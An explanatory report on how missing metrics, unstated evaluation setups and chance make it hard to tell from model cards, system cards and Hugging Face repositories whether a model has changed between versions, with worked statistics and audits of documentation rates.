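# Missing and inconsistent metrics in model cards and repositories, and why they leave model changes unverifiable

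## What do model cards and repositories record about performance?

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a machine learning model, describing its uses, training, evaluation results and limits. For many people who download or pay to use a model, the card is most of what they have to go on when a new version comes out. Suppose a newspaper uses a model to flag toxic reader comments. The card for version 1 reports an accuracy of 95%, and the card for version 2 reports an F1 score of 0.76. The newspaper can't tell from these cards whether to upgrade, because the two metrics aren't directly comparable.

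### What goes into a score

Suppose the developer tested both versions on the same 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. A fixed set of test items like this, together with a rule for scoring the answers, is a benchmark. The metric is the rule that turns the model's answers into a number. Accuracy is the share of comments the model labels correctly, so 95% means 50 mistakes. F1 gives no credit for harmless comments that the model rightly leaves alone:

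F1 = (2 × toxic comments caught) / (2 × toxic comments caught + false alarms + misses)

If all 50 of version 1's mistakes were misses, it caught 50 toxic comments and its F1 is 100/150, or 0.67. If all 50 were false alarms, it caught all 100 and its F1 is 200/250, or 0.80. Version 2's F1 of 0.76 falls between the two, so version 2 could be better or worse than version 1. The two versions could also be the same model, because one that catches 80 toxic comments and raises 30 false alarms has an accuracy of 95% and an F1 of 0.76.

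The evaluation setup is everything besides the model that affects a score, including the metric. For the comment filter, it also includes the choice of comments, any cleaning of the text beforehand, and a cut-off, which someone has to choose, for how high the model's output probability must be (0.5 or 0.8, for example) to count as toxic. A chat model's setup has more parts, including the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings (which control how random the answers are), tools such as web search, and the number of attempts per question. Developers usually run evaluations with an evaluation harness, software that feeds the items to the model, collects the answers and computes the scores. One example is LightEval, an open-source library mentioned in *Evaluate on the Hub*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing models.

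### What the original proposal asked for

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page record in nine sections that would accompany every released model. The researchers worried mainly about models that fail some groups of people more than others, so they asked developers to break results down by group. They cite Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face. They were less concerned with comparing one version with the next, but their proposal still covers much of what such a comparison needs.

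Under "Metrics", the developer should name the measures and explain why they chose those over others. They should also give any decision threshold (the cut-off above) and the reason for it, and explain how they estimated uncertainty, for example by averaging five runs. Under "Evaluation Data", they should list the datasets, explain why they chose them and describe the preprocessing. Mitchell and colleagues wanted these to include datasets that outsiders can obtain. In the opening section, the developer should give the model version and answer the question "how does it differ from previous versions?"

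One of the two sample cards in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" is a good example of how to record a change in performance between versions. It covers TOXICITY, a real comment-scoring model from the company Jigsaw, and presents results for versions 1 and 5 together. Both sets of results use the same test set, made by swapping identity terms into template sentences, and the same metric, pinned AUC. This metric measures how well a model separates toxic from non-toxic comments about a given group, whatever the cut-off. Version 1 did poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", and version 5 performed more evenly. Because the test stayed the same, a reader can attribute the difference to the model. The paper concludes from this example that developers should update the card with every release.

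Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results. They also recommended outside audits, and they left companies free to keep sensitive details private. Their list of card entries suits the models of its time. It omits prompts, tools and the number of attempts, which need reporting for a chat model but not for a smile detector.

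Model cards are now the usual way to document shared models, but they remain optional. Hugging Face tells developers in its *LLM Course documentation* that they do not have to write a card or fill in every section. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models and found that about a third had no card.

### System cards

Companies that run a model on their own servers tend to publish a longer document called a system card, which usually reports safety and capability tests. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea, on the grounds that documenting the model alone is not enough because risk depends on the data, the model and the product together. The system card in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers both changes to the model and measures outside it, such as monitoring and usage policies.

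These documents have become much longer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. It reports tests in seven areas, from cyberattack skills to healthcare questions, and identifies the configuration covered in each section. Unless otherwise specified, the results come from the finished model rather than an earlier stage of training.

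Such labels are easy to get wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous release, Claude Fable 5, opens with a list of corrections made two days after publication. Anthropic had labelled figures in three sections "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It had also listed the setting for the model's best result on the Vending-Bench benchmark as "max effort" instead of "high effort", so a reader trying to reproduce that result from the original card would have used the wrong setting. The changelog shows readers what was corrected, which many documents don't do.

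### How a repository tracks changes

Developers who give a model away usually publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, in a model repository. On Hugging Face, a repository is a folder that uses Git, a version-control system, to keep a history of its files. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic unit of this history, the commit, as a set of changes to the repository at one point in time. A commit can leave the weights unchanged. In the paper's example, the history of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct includes edits to the documentation, configuration files and tokenizer, the component that cuts text into pieces before the model reads it.

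A revision is the state of a repository after a commit. Git gives each revision a hash, a long string of letters and digits that always refers to the same files. Because hashes are hard to remember, Git also has names that point to them. A branch is a name that moves forward with each new commit, and the main branch is normally called "main". NSIDC's short Git tutorial, *Label (AKA tag) a version so we can come back to it*, explains that a tag stays where the developer put it. This makes tags suitable for marking a release such as "v1.0". However, Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository* includes a command for deleting tags, so a careful user writes down the hash.

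Many users don't record which revision of a model they downloaded. According to NVIDIA's *utils.hf download utils*, the documentation for a tool that fetches models from Hugging Face, a download with no stated revision gets the latest version on the main branch. Two people who run the same line of code a month apart can therefore get different files.

Nothing obliges a developer to use tags either, and habits differ:

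- The repository of CoreNLP, a set of language tools from Stanford, has tags such as 4.2.2 and 4.3.0, as Castaño and colleagues show.
- Poro-34B keeps checkpoints from different stages of training on separate branches, according to a forum thread, *Tagging (with git tags) models for versioning*.
- Some developers do nothing in particular. revuze, in *Hub and Versioning, how to save a new version?*, asked how to save a new version of a model and learned that every upload already creates a commit, in effect a new version. The repository in question had two such commits, both with the message "add model".

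Developers most often release a major new version in a new repository. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a separate repository for each set of weights, so that each model has its own address and download count and is easier to find in a search. But a commit history covers only one repository, so while Git can list every line edited between two revisions of version 1, it has no record of what changed between version 1 and version 2.

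A developer can link an older model to a newer one by adding a single line, `new_version`, to the older model's card. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that if version 2's card in turn names a version 3, the link on version 1's page goes straight to version 3, so anyone tracing changes step by step could miss version 2. Hugging Face's *Next Steps* warns that duplicating a model with the site's own button squashes all earlier commits into one, which can erase the model's history in the copy.

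### Where the scores sit

A developer can report a score in at least five places, and may use several at once. On Hugging Face, the model card is a file named `README.md`. Most of it is free text, where the developer can put a results table in any form. The file starts with a block of machine-readable metadata, which can also hold results. The repository may also contain a separate results file, in a newer format that Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes. The other two places, a research paper and a page on the company's website, are outside the repository.

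A score can be recorded in a structured format and still be unclear. Hugging Face illustrates the metadata block with part of an entry for Yi-34B, a language model from the company 01.AI. The dataset is ARC, a set of science questions, and the value is 64.59. The field for the type of metric contains "AI2 Reasoning Challenge (25-Shot)", which is the benchmark's full name and a detail of the evaluation setup. "25-shot" means that the prompt included 25 solved examples. The entry doesn't name a metric, so a reader would probably guess accuracy but would have to follow the link to the source, a public leaderboard, to check. Developers who copied Hugging Face's example faithfully will have left out the metric too.

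These sources also differ in what they preserve. When someone changes a score in a repository, the commit history keeps the old number. If a model card only links to a paper, Hugging Face records the paper's identifier but not its results. A company page has no public history unless the company keeps one. Company pages also mix measurements with other kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with feats from prerelease testing, such as a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, and says the models generate text up to 30% faster than their predecessors. The speed figure compares versions, but there is no version 5.1 result to compare with the proof.

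In most of these places, developers report on their own models. Hugging Face notes that the scores in a model card often come from the model's author, unlike those on community leaderboards, where someone runs or collects results for many models. A developer's own table can also combine results it produced with results it collected. Anthropic explains in its system card for version 5.1 that its figures for competitors' models generally come from those competitors' publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself.

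### Three meanings of "the model has changed"

Users who ask whether a model has changed may mean its weights, its behaviour or the system around it, each of which can change separately.

The weights change when the developer trains the model further or quantises it, which means rounding the weights so that the model needs less memory. A new weights file may contain the old weights converted to a safer file format, as Hugging Face advises. New weights may also make little difference to the answers. A quantised model is supposed to behave almost like the original, and the same checklist asks developers to document how far its performance differs.

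A model's behaviour, meaning what it does with a given input, can change while its weights stay fixed, for example when someone edits the tokenizer or changes a setting. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lets users adjust how much reasoning effort the model applies, so the same model can give quite different answers to the same question.

The surrounding system is everything between the user and the weights: the hidden instructions that a company puts before each conversation (the system prompt), the filters that block some requests, and the routing that sends a request to one model or another. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt improved Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* calls this a deliberate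 blurring of what "the model" is. The blurring is real, but the intent is harder to establish, because a company that sells the whole package has an ordinary reason to describe it that way.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models make it unusually easy to separate the effect of the weights from that of the rest of the system, because each pair has identical weights and differs only in its safeguards. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards passed requests on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. In the next pair, Mythos 5.1 scored 5.1 points higher than Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A developer's blog post, *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with unrelated tasks. A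 single blogger's interpretation calls for some caution, but since the weights are identical, the gap must come from the safeguards, some other part of the setup or chance. Someone who saw only the two scores would naturally conclude that Mythos was the better-trained model.

A repository's hash identifies the exact version of the weights and the files stored with them. It doesn't cover filters or routers that run on a company's servers. If a company serves a model without releasing the weights, the public has no such hash to check.

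## What must be known before two scores can show that a model has changed?

A reader who can't compare two versions' weights has to judge from their scores whether the model changed. Suppose version 1 scored 82% on a benchmark and version 2 scored 84%. The new version may be better, but the developer may also have changed the prompt, or version 2 may have got a few more questions right by chance. The reader has to rule out the other two explanations before attributing the gain to a better model.

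### A score depends on the model, the setup and chance

A score can be written as

score = A(model, setup) + chance

Here A is the average the model would get if someone could ask it an unlimited number of similar questions in the same way. Chance covers which questions ended up in the test and which answers the model happened to give. Subtracting version 1's score from version 2's gives

difference = model effect + setup effect + chance

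model effect = A(version 2, old setup) − A(version 1, old setup)

setup effect = A(version 2, new setup) − A(version 2, old setup)

If the developer kept the setup the same, the setup effect is zero, and the difference in scores reflects only the model effect and chance. If the developer changed the setup, the reader needs to know how much that change affected version 2's score in particular. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning might help an older model a lot but do little for a newer one that already reasons that way.

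Even when two models are tested with the same setup, the result holds only for that setup, because the difference between the models can depend on it. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the copies behaved like one trained only on correct advice until the harmful share went above three-quarters. With reasoning off, the same copies got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A developer who tested only with reasoning on could truthfully report no change, while a customer who turned reasoning off to save money would get different behaviour.

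### When a score or its setup is missing

If version 1's card has no score for a benchmark, version 2's 84% is no evidence of change, because there is no earlier score to compare it with. A score in a different metric is nearly as bad. For the newspaper's comment filter, version 1's accuracy only narrowed its F1 to a range. A missing score is weak evidence of whether the model did well or poorly, because developers have a reason to leave out poor results but also drop benchmarks that have become too easy or too expensive to run.

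Some claims of "no change" are published without the numbers needed to check them. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original. Four of them lacked basic information, such as the number of test items, the original model's score, or any numerical results outside a chart image. Two of those four are among the most-cited results in the field.

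Sometimes both scores exist but the setups differ. If the developer has stated both setups, a reader can at least see what needs correcting, and some corrections are easy. When only the scoring rule has changed, anyone with the saved answers can rescore them without running either model. Sometimes it's enough to know which score the difference in setup favors. If version 2 scored higher despite having fewer attempts per question and no web search, the improvement due to the model itself is probably at least as large as the gap between the scores.

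Changed questions are harder to deal with. While matching up results from a public leaderboard, Singh found pairs in which the original model and its compressed copy had no test items in common, which the averages could not reveal. For a fair match, Singh counted an item only if both models received exactly the same prompt, and a comparison only if at least 99% of the shared items passed that check.

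An unstated setup is the hardest case to repair, because the reader doesn't know whether there is anything to correct, and it is also the usual case. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them, such as the prompt template or the sampling temperature. A reader can assume that the setup stayed the same, which is reasonable for two scores that one team produced a month apart with one harness, but a poor guess for scores from different teams or years. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared format for results that leaves an unknown setting blank instead of filling in a default, so that nobody later mistakes a guess for a recorded setting.

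### How large a gap can chance produce?

Suppose both versions answered the same 500 questions under identical setups. Version 1 got 410 right (82%), and version 2 got 420 right (84%).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. The 82% is then an estimate of how version 1 would do on the whole pool. Its standard error, roughly the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is

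standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. This gives 1.7 points for version 1 and 1.6 for version 2. With only the two averages to go on, a reader has to combine the errors as if each version had answered its own separate set of questions:

standard error of the difference = √(1.7² + 1.6²) ≈ 2.4 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so here it runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 6.7. Because this range includes zero, the 2-point gain could be due to chance.

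The number of questions in a benchmark affects whether chance could explain a difference between two scores. Miller gives an invented example in which a model called Dreadnought beats another, Galleon, by about 3 points on two benchmarks out of three. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on the third, which has 5,000 mathematics questions. Only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance. Miller estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

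Version 2 got ten more of these 500 questions right, but the gain can still be noise. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider pool of similar questions. Two models can differ reliably on the test's own questions without differing reliably on the wider pool. Most users care about the wider pool because they will ask their own questions.

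Scores on fixed questions aren't fully stable either. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same Llama model twice with the same command, at temperature zero, which in theory removes all randomness from the answers. Still, 1.3% of the items changed between right and wrong, and moving to other hardware or serving software raised this to as much as 2.8%. The researchers attribute the changes to tiny rounding errors that accumulate during computation. Such changes mostly cancel out, and the average over about 25,000 items never moved by more than 0.14 points. On a 500-item test, though, the same rates would mean 7 to 14 changed items with no change to the model. Kaplan therefore starts by comparing a model with itself, to learn how much apparent change is noise.

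### Comparing the versions item by item

An error of 2.4 points is usually too pessimistic for two versions of the same model. They sat the same exam, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, breaks each score into parts:

score on an item = overall average + model effect + item effect + leftover noise

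Subtracting version 1's score from version 2's on the same item removes the overall average and the item effect, leaving only noise and the difference between the models. The equation has no term for the setup, so the subtraction works only if both versions ran under the same setup.

Miller's paired formula puts this into practice. For each item, take version 2's score minus version 1's. The result is +1 if the new version fixed the item, −1 if it broke it, and 0 if nothing changed. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by √n. For items marked simply right or wrong, this comes very close to

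standard error of the difference = √(fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)² / n) / n

The table applies it to two possible histories behind the same pair of averages, 82% and 84%.

| What the reader knows | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages only | 2 points | 2.4 points | −2.7 to +6.7 |
| 14 items fixed, 4 broken | 2 points | 0.8 points | +0.3 to +3.7 |
| 60 items fixed, 50 broken | 2 points | 2.1 points | −2.1 to +6.1 |

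Suppose version 1 scores 82% and version 2 scores 84% on the same 500 questions. If version 2 fixed 14 of version 1's wrong answers and broke 4 of its right ones, the gain is detectable. If it fixed 60 and broke 50, the gain is within noise, and version 2 gives wrong answers to about one in eight of the questions that version 1 got right. A reader who has only the averages can't tell these cases apart, because those averages are compatible with any number of broken answers from 0 to 80.

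Kübler and colleagues reach the same kind of verdict with McNemar's 1947 test, which ignores every item on which the versions agree. If the versions are equally good, each remaining item is like a fair coin toss. Eighteen tosses give a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 only about 3% of the time, while 110 tosses give one at least as uneven as 60 to 50 about 39% of the time. The test also deals with the noise from rerunning a model. A rerun alone might change nearly 18 items out of 500, but it should be as likely to break an item as to fix one.

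A developer could make this check possible by publishing only the counts of fixed and broken items, without releasing every answer. Miller asks developers to publish the paired error and the correlation between the two models' scores. In the example, the correlation is 0.87 when 18 items change and 0.22 when 110 do, and a reader could work out the standard error from the correlation alone. The full item-level results are more useful because they also show which items broke.

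As a rule of thumb, readers who have only the averages can assume that the paired error is about the same as the error of a single score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that this holds on many benchmarks. Here the error would be 1.7 points, so a 2-point gain would still be within noise. This assumes that the two versions' results differ on about 74 of the 500 items. Closely related versions may differ on far fewer, in which case the rule would make a real gain look like noise.

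Wang also refines Miller's method by measuring separately how much noise comes from the choice of questions and how much from variation in the model's answers. In paired comparisons, the variation in answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, and a developer can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the results. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that each solve about half can detect a difference only if it is at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because that changes the behaviour under test.

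Other complications make the true error larger than the simple formulas suggest:

- Questions often come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.
- Small tests need different methods. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual formulas understate the uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred items.
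- Many comparisons produce some false alarms. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs, at least one pair appeared to differ 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for this in a public ranking of nine models and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant.

The last problem also affects a developer who tests a new version on 20 benchmarks and reports only the one whose score changed. If the 20 results were independent and the model's true performance had not changed, the chance of at least one difference being significant at the 5% level would be 64%.

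Pairing scores by question doesn't make every difference between models significant. Mandujano Reyes tested six models from three developers on 1,497 shared questions. Of the 15 comparisons between models, 5 showed a significant difference with or without pairing, and only 3 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Equal scores don't show that a model is unchanged

A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used the term for image classifiers, and it applies equally well to language models. A mistake that the new version corrects is a positive flip, a term used in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). The change in accuracy depends only on the difference between the two counts. If version 2 had fixed 50 items and broken 50,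 both cards would show 82%.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) reported this cancellation in compressed models, and Singh has since measured how common it is. Among 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy. In 128 of these, the two models got different items right. The median share of changed items across all 145 was 7.2%. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. That case isn't typical, because exact ties are easier to get on a small test and the model was a volunteer's compression from 2023. All of these comparisons involve compressed copies rather than new versions, but gains and losses cancel in the same way for both.

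Researchers disagree about how much flips matter. Dutta and colleagues want developers to report them because accuracy can hide large changes in behaviour. Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur when nothing has changed, and that their number is a poor guide to quality. In their tests, one compressed version of Llama flipped 8.7% of items with no detectable loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and clearly got worse. Both sides have a point, because whether a model got worse and whether it changed are different questions. The balance between fixed and broken items is evidence of whether it got better or worse, but a total clearly above what a rerun produces is evidence that it changed, which matters to anyone whose product depended on one of the broken answers.

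A statistical test that finds no difference doesn't prove that the two versions are the same either, because a small enough test will never find one. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. Singh goes further and asks developers to declare in advance a margin within which they would consider a difference negligible, and then to show that the true difference falls within it. This takes a lot of data. If the two versions both scored 82% and disagreed on 110 of 500 items, developers using Singh's formula would need about 3,400 items to have an 80% chance of showing that the versions are within 2 points of each other. None of the 16 claims in Singh's audit came with such a margin.

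Even a successful test of this kind would cover only the average, and 22% of the items would still have flipped. Right-or-wrong marks also don't show when one wrong answer replaces another. When Singh compared two compressed copies of the same model on mathematics problems, 17.7% of the items changed between right and wrong, but 28.7% of the answers changed. An overall score can also stay the same when one area shifts. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found clear shifts in two but none in the combined score.

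### Different weights don't show that behaviour has changed

Two revisions with different hashes can hold the same weights, and even new weights may not change anything users would notice. For example, reordering the units inside a neural network layer, along with their connections, changes the file but leaves the network computing the same function, apart from rounding.

Knowing that a model's weights have changed isn't enough to predict how its answers or accuracy will change, and compressed models are the closest thing to a practical test of this. Kübler and colleagues found no detectable loss of accuracy in three 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B, although all three had different weights from the original. However, between 7% and 9% of the items flipped, several times the rate for a plain rerun, so the answers did change. One 8-bit version of the larger Llama 3.3 70B flipped only 3.2%, again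 with no detectable loss. That is close to the smaller model's rate on different hardware, but the researchers didn't report a rerun of the larger model, so its own noise level is unknown. A 4-bit version of the 8B model lost a clear 1.7 points.

### Do large gaps need this much care?

If a model's score rises from 40% to 80% on 500 questions, item-level results aren't needed to rule out chance. The unpaired standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the gain is 14 times the error.

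The evaluation setup must also be known, because its effect on scores doesn't shrink as the test grows. According to Batzner and colleagues, the same LLaMA 65B model has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, because the evaluators used different harnesses. Singh raised a model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 23% to 57% by changing only the filter that picks out the final answer. In one test by Kübler and colleagues, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original. The researchers suspected a bug in the serving software, because the drop was much less severe when they tried the model in another program. A reader who saw only the two scores would conclude that compression had ruined the model.

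So the objection holds when the gap is larger than any plausible setup effect, which can't be judged without some knowledge of the setup. If the developer kept the same questions, prompt, harness and scoring rule, and only the hardware is unknown, a 40-point gain can safely be credited to the model. If nobody has stated how the harness extracted the answers, even a 30-point gain may not be safe to credit to the model. Some achievements are convincing on their own, and Wang gives the example of a model solving an important open problem, where a single success would be enough.

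Even a large, real gain can hide many negative flips. If the score on a 500-item test rises from 40% to 80%, version 2 could have gotten wrong as many as 100 of the 200 questions that version 1 got right.

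## How often are evaluation results missing from model documentation?

Most model cards on Hugging Face don't include an evaluation score, so readers can't use them to compare two versions of a model. In the three largest audits of the site, researchers found evaluation information for only 6% to 16% of the models or cards they counted. The share is higher for popular models, and it was above 90% in one sample of 100 cards. It depends heavily on which models researchers pick and what they count as evaluation information.

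### Three large counts

For *Robustness Gym*, Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021) collected every model card on Hugging Face on 22 September 2020. Of the 3,301 models, 2,133 had a card, but more than half of those cards were empty. Only 197 models (6.0%) had a card with any evaluation information. Even for models trained on the same task, developers reported results in different ways.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found an evaluation section in 15.4% of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and a training section in 74.3%. Among the cards of the 100 most downloaded models, 47.0% had an evaluation section. The data came from October 2022, when the site hosted 74,970 models. Software sorted the text of the cards into sections by searching for keywords in the headings and the body.

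Evaluation sections don't always contain results. When Liang and colleagues grouped the sentences in these sections by topic, they found sentences about metrics and results in only 26.9% of the sections. That would mean about 4% of all cards give results, but the true figure is probably higher because the software removed tables before the analysis, and many developers put their scores in tables.

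Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 of the 700,072 models on the site in June 2024, excluding those that had restricted access or weren't ready to use. Developers had documented evaluations for about 15.9% of these models and risks for 2.2%. In a subset of 7,902 models with fuller records, developers who reported an evaluation were also more likely to describe risks.

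### Two smaller samples

In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) studied the cards of the 500 most downloaded models that sort text into positive, negative and neutral. Four annotators marked 39 entries on each card as complete, partial or missing. By this count, about 74% of the models had no evaluation information. Yet the researchers also report that about 60% had no score, which would leave 40% with one.

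The two figures can't both be shares of models, because a model with a published score has at least some evaluation information. The 74% is most likely an average over the entries in the evaluation section, such as test data, metrics and results. A card that gives only an F1 score would then count as mostly blank.

The 74% is also a poor guide to the models people use. Kadasi and colleagues found 1,207 sentiment models, and the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of the downloads. So about 400 of the 500 cards belong to models that hardly anyone downloads. More popular models tended to have fuller cards, with a correlation of 0.62 between download rank and the share of complete entries. Fuller cards were only a weak sign of a better model, with correlations of at most 0.23.

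At the other extreme, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards. They chose cards from a range of model types, sizes and uses, and counted a topic as present even if the developer mentioned it only superficially. They also found 52 names for evaluation sections, which suggests that a keyword search could easily miss some. The software that Liang and colleagues used couldn't categorize about a tenth of all sections.

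Mamirov and colleagues also scored 50 models for transparency, and xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%. The scorecard covers safety tests, training data and energy use, but it has no row for ordinary benchmark results, so a developer could get full marks without publishing an accuracy figure.

### Why these figures don't show a trend

| Audit | Date of data | Sample | What qualified | Share |
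|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | September 2020 | 3,301 models | Any evaluation information in the card | 6.0% |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards | An evaluation section, found by keyword | 15.4% |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | Evaluation documentation from the developer | 15.9% |
| Kadasi and colleagues | August 2024 | 500 sentiment models | A score | About 40% |
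| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 cards | Evaluation metrics, even in passing | Over 90% |

Someone who read down the last column would conclude that documentation has improved enormously since 2020. But the first two rows alone support three different stories, depending on the base:

- As a share of all models, evaluation information barely changed. It went from 6.0% in 2020 to about 6.6% in 2022, if models without a card count as having none.
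- As a share of all cards, it rose from 9.2% to 15.4%.
- As a share of cards with any text in them, it was 21.4% in 2020. The 2022 figure of 15.4% would then be a fall, unless many of the later cards were also close to empty.

The share of models with a card fell from 64.6% in 2020 to 42.8% in 2022, and was 67.0% in the 2025 count by Laufer and colleagues. A higher share does not necessarily mean that more results are reported. Laufer and colleagues found that as developers build on one another's models, the cards get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

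The five audits also differ in what they count as an evaluation result. A card that says "we evaluated this model on held-out tweets" might pass a keyword search, but it wouldn't count where a score is required. The audits' results would probably differ even if the researchers had all used the same cards on the same day.

The best evidence of a trend comes from a single study, because its method stays the same. Liang and colleagues estimated that the share of model cards with an evaluation section was falling by 0.08 percentage points a week up to October 2022, or about 4 points a year, after adjusting for the type of model. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so the fall could reflect an influx of new developers rather than individual developers becoming more careless.

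### Do developers overstate the scores they report?

Kadasi and colleagues ran models on three public datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news, and about 88% of the models scored lower than the figure in their card. The researchers write that 88% of model authors overstate their models' performance, but their data don't support this. To show that a developer overstated a score, they would have had to repeat the developer's test and get a lower number, which they couldn't do because almost none of the cards identified the test set.

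The 88% also covers only some of the 500 models. It excludes the 60% with no score, another 10% that didn't report macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels), and 4% that failed to run. If these groups don't overlap, the comparison covers about a quarter of the sample.

A change in test data can lower a model's score without any dishonesty. For example, the researchers single out german-sentiment-bert as a popular model that performs poorly. It ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by F1 on the easier tweets. Those tweets are in English, though, and a model built for German can fail on them even if its developer reported its German results accurately.

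Unclear labels may have lowered some of the measured scores as well. Of the 500 models, 23% gave outputs such as "Label0" or "Label1", with no reliable way to tell which one meant "positive", and a wrong guess would give a good model a very low score. The choice of test data favoured the developers, because the researchers tested on the complete datasets, including the training portions, and most of the models with known training data had trained on one of the three.

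The researchers also built a new test from 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics in ten Asian countries. The models' average F1 on this test was 0.41, compared with 0.74 in the cards. The four people who labelled the comments often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement, so no model could have matched all of their labels.

These results are good evidence that a score in a model card is a poor guide to how the model will do on other text. Some developers may well have inflated their scores too, but nobody can tell which developers did unless they name their test sets.

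### What the Evaluation Cards audit measures

Reuel and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They started from scores that someone had already published, for example on a leaderboard or in a harness log, so a model with no scores never entered their audit. By June 2026 they had 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. After matching up different spellings of the same name, they had 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric. They then computed four signals:

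- Reproducibility: the software flags a combination if the record lacks the temperature or the maximum length of the model's output. For agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the record also needs the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. A single blank is enough for a flag.
- Completeness: this signal describes the benchmark and not the model. It is the average over 28 fields, such as the benchmark's goals, scoring rule and known limitations. A filled field counts as 1 and a blank one as 0, while a field with several parts can count as a fraction.
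- Provenance: this shows whether a score is first-party (from the model's developer), third-party (from someone independent) or a joint effort, and whether anyone else has reported the same combination. It also lists risks associated with the benchmark.
- Comparability: the software flags a combination if its published scores are too far apart, whether they come from different organisations or from one organisation using different setups.

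The rule for "too far apart" is

(highest score − lowest score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) > 0.05

On a test scored from 0 to 100, this means a gap of more than 5 points.

### Almost no published score comes with its settings

Reuel and colleagues flagged 96.5% of combinations, most of which lacked both basic settings. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of all combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. None of the combinations for agent benchmarks included the evaluation plan or the limits. Even for GPT-5, which had 213 results from 19 organisations, only 11 results included both basic settings.

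An ordinary benchmark result passes this check even when its prompt, random seed and hardware are missing, so the 3.5% that passed may still be impossible to reproduce. But the missing setting doesn't affect some of the flagged results. In many multiple-choice tests, for example, temperature has no effect because the harness compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options.

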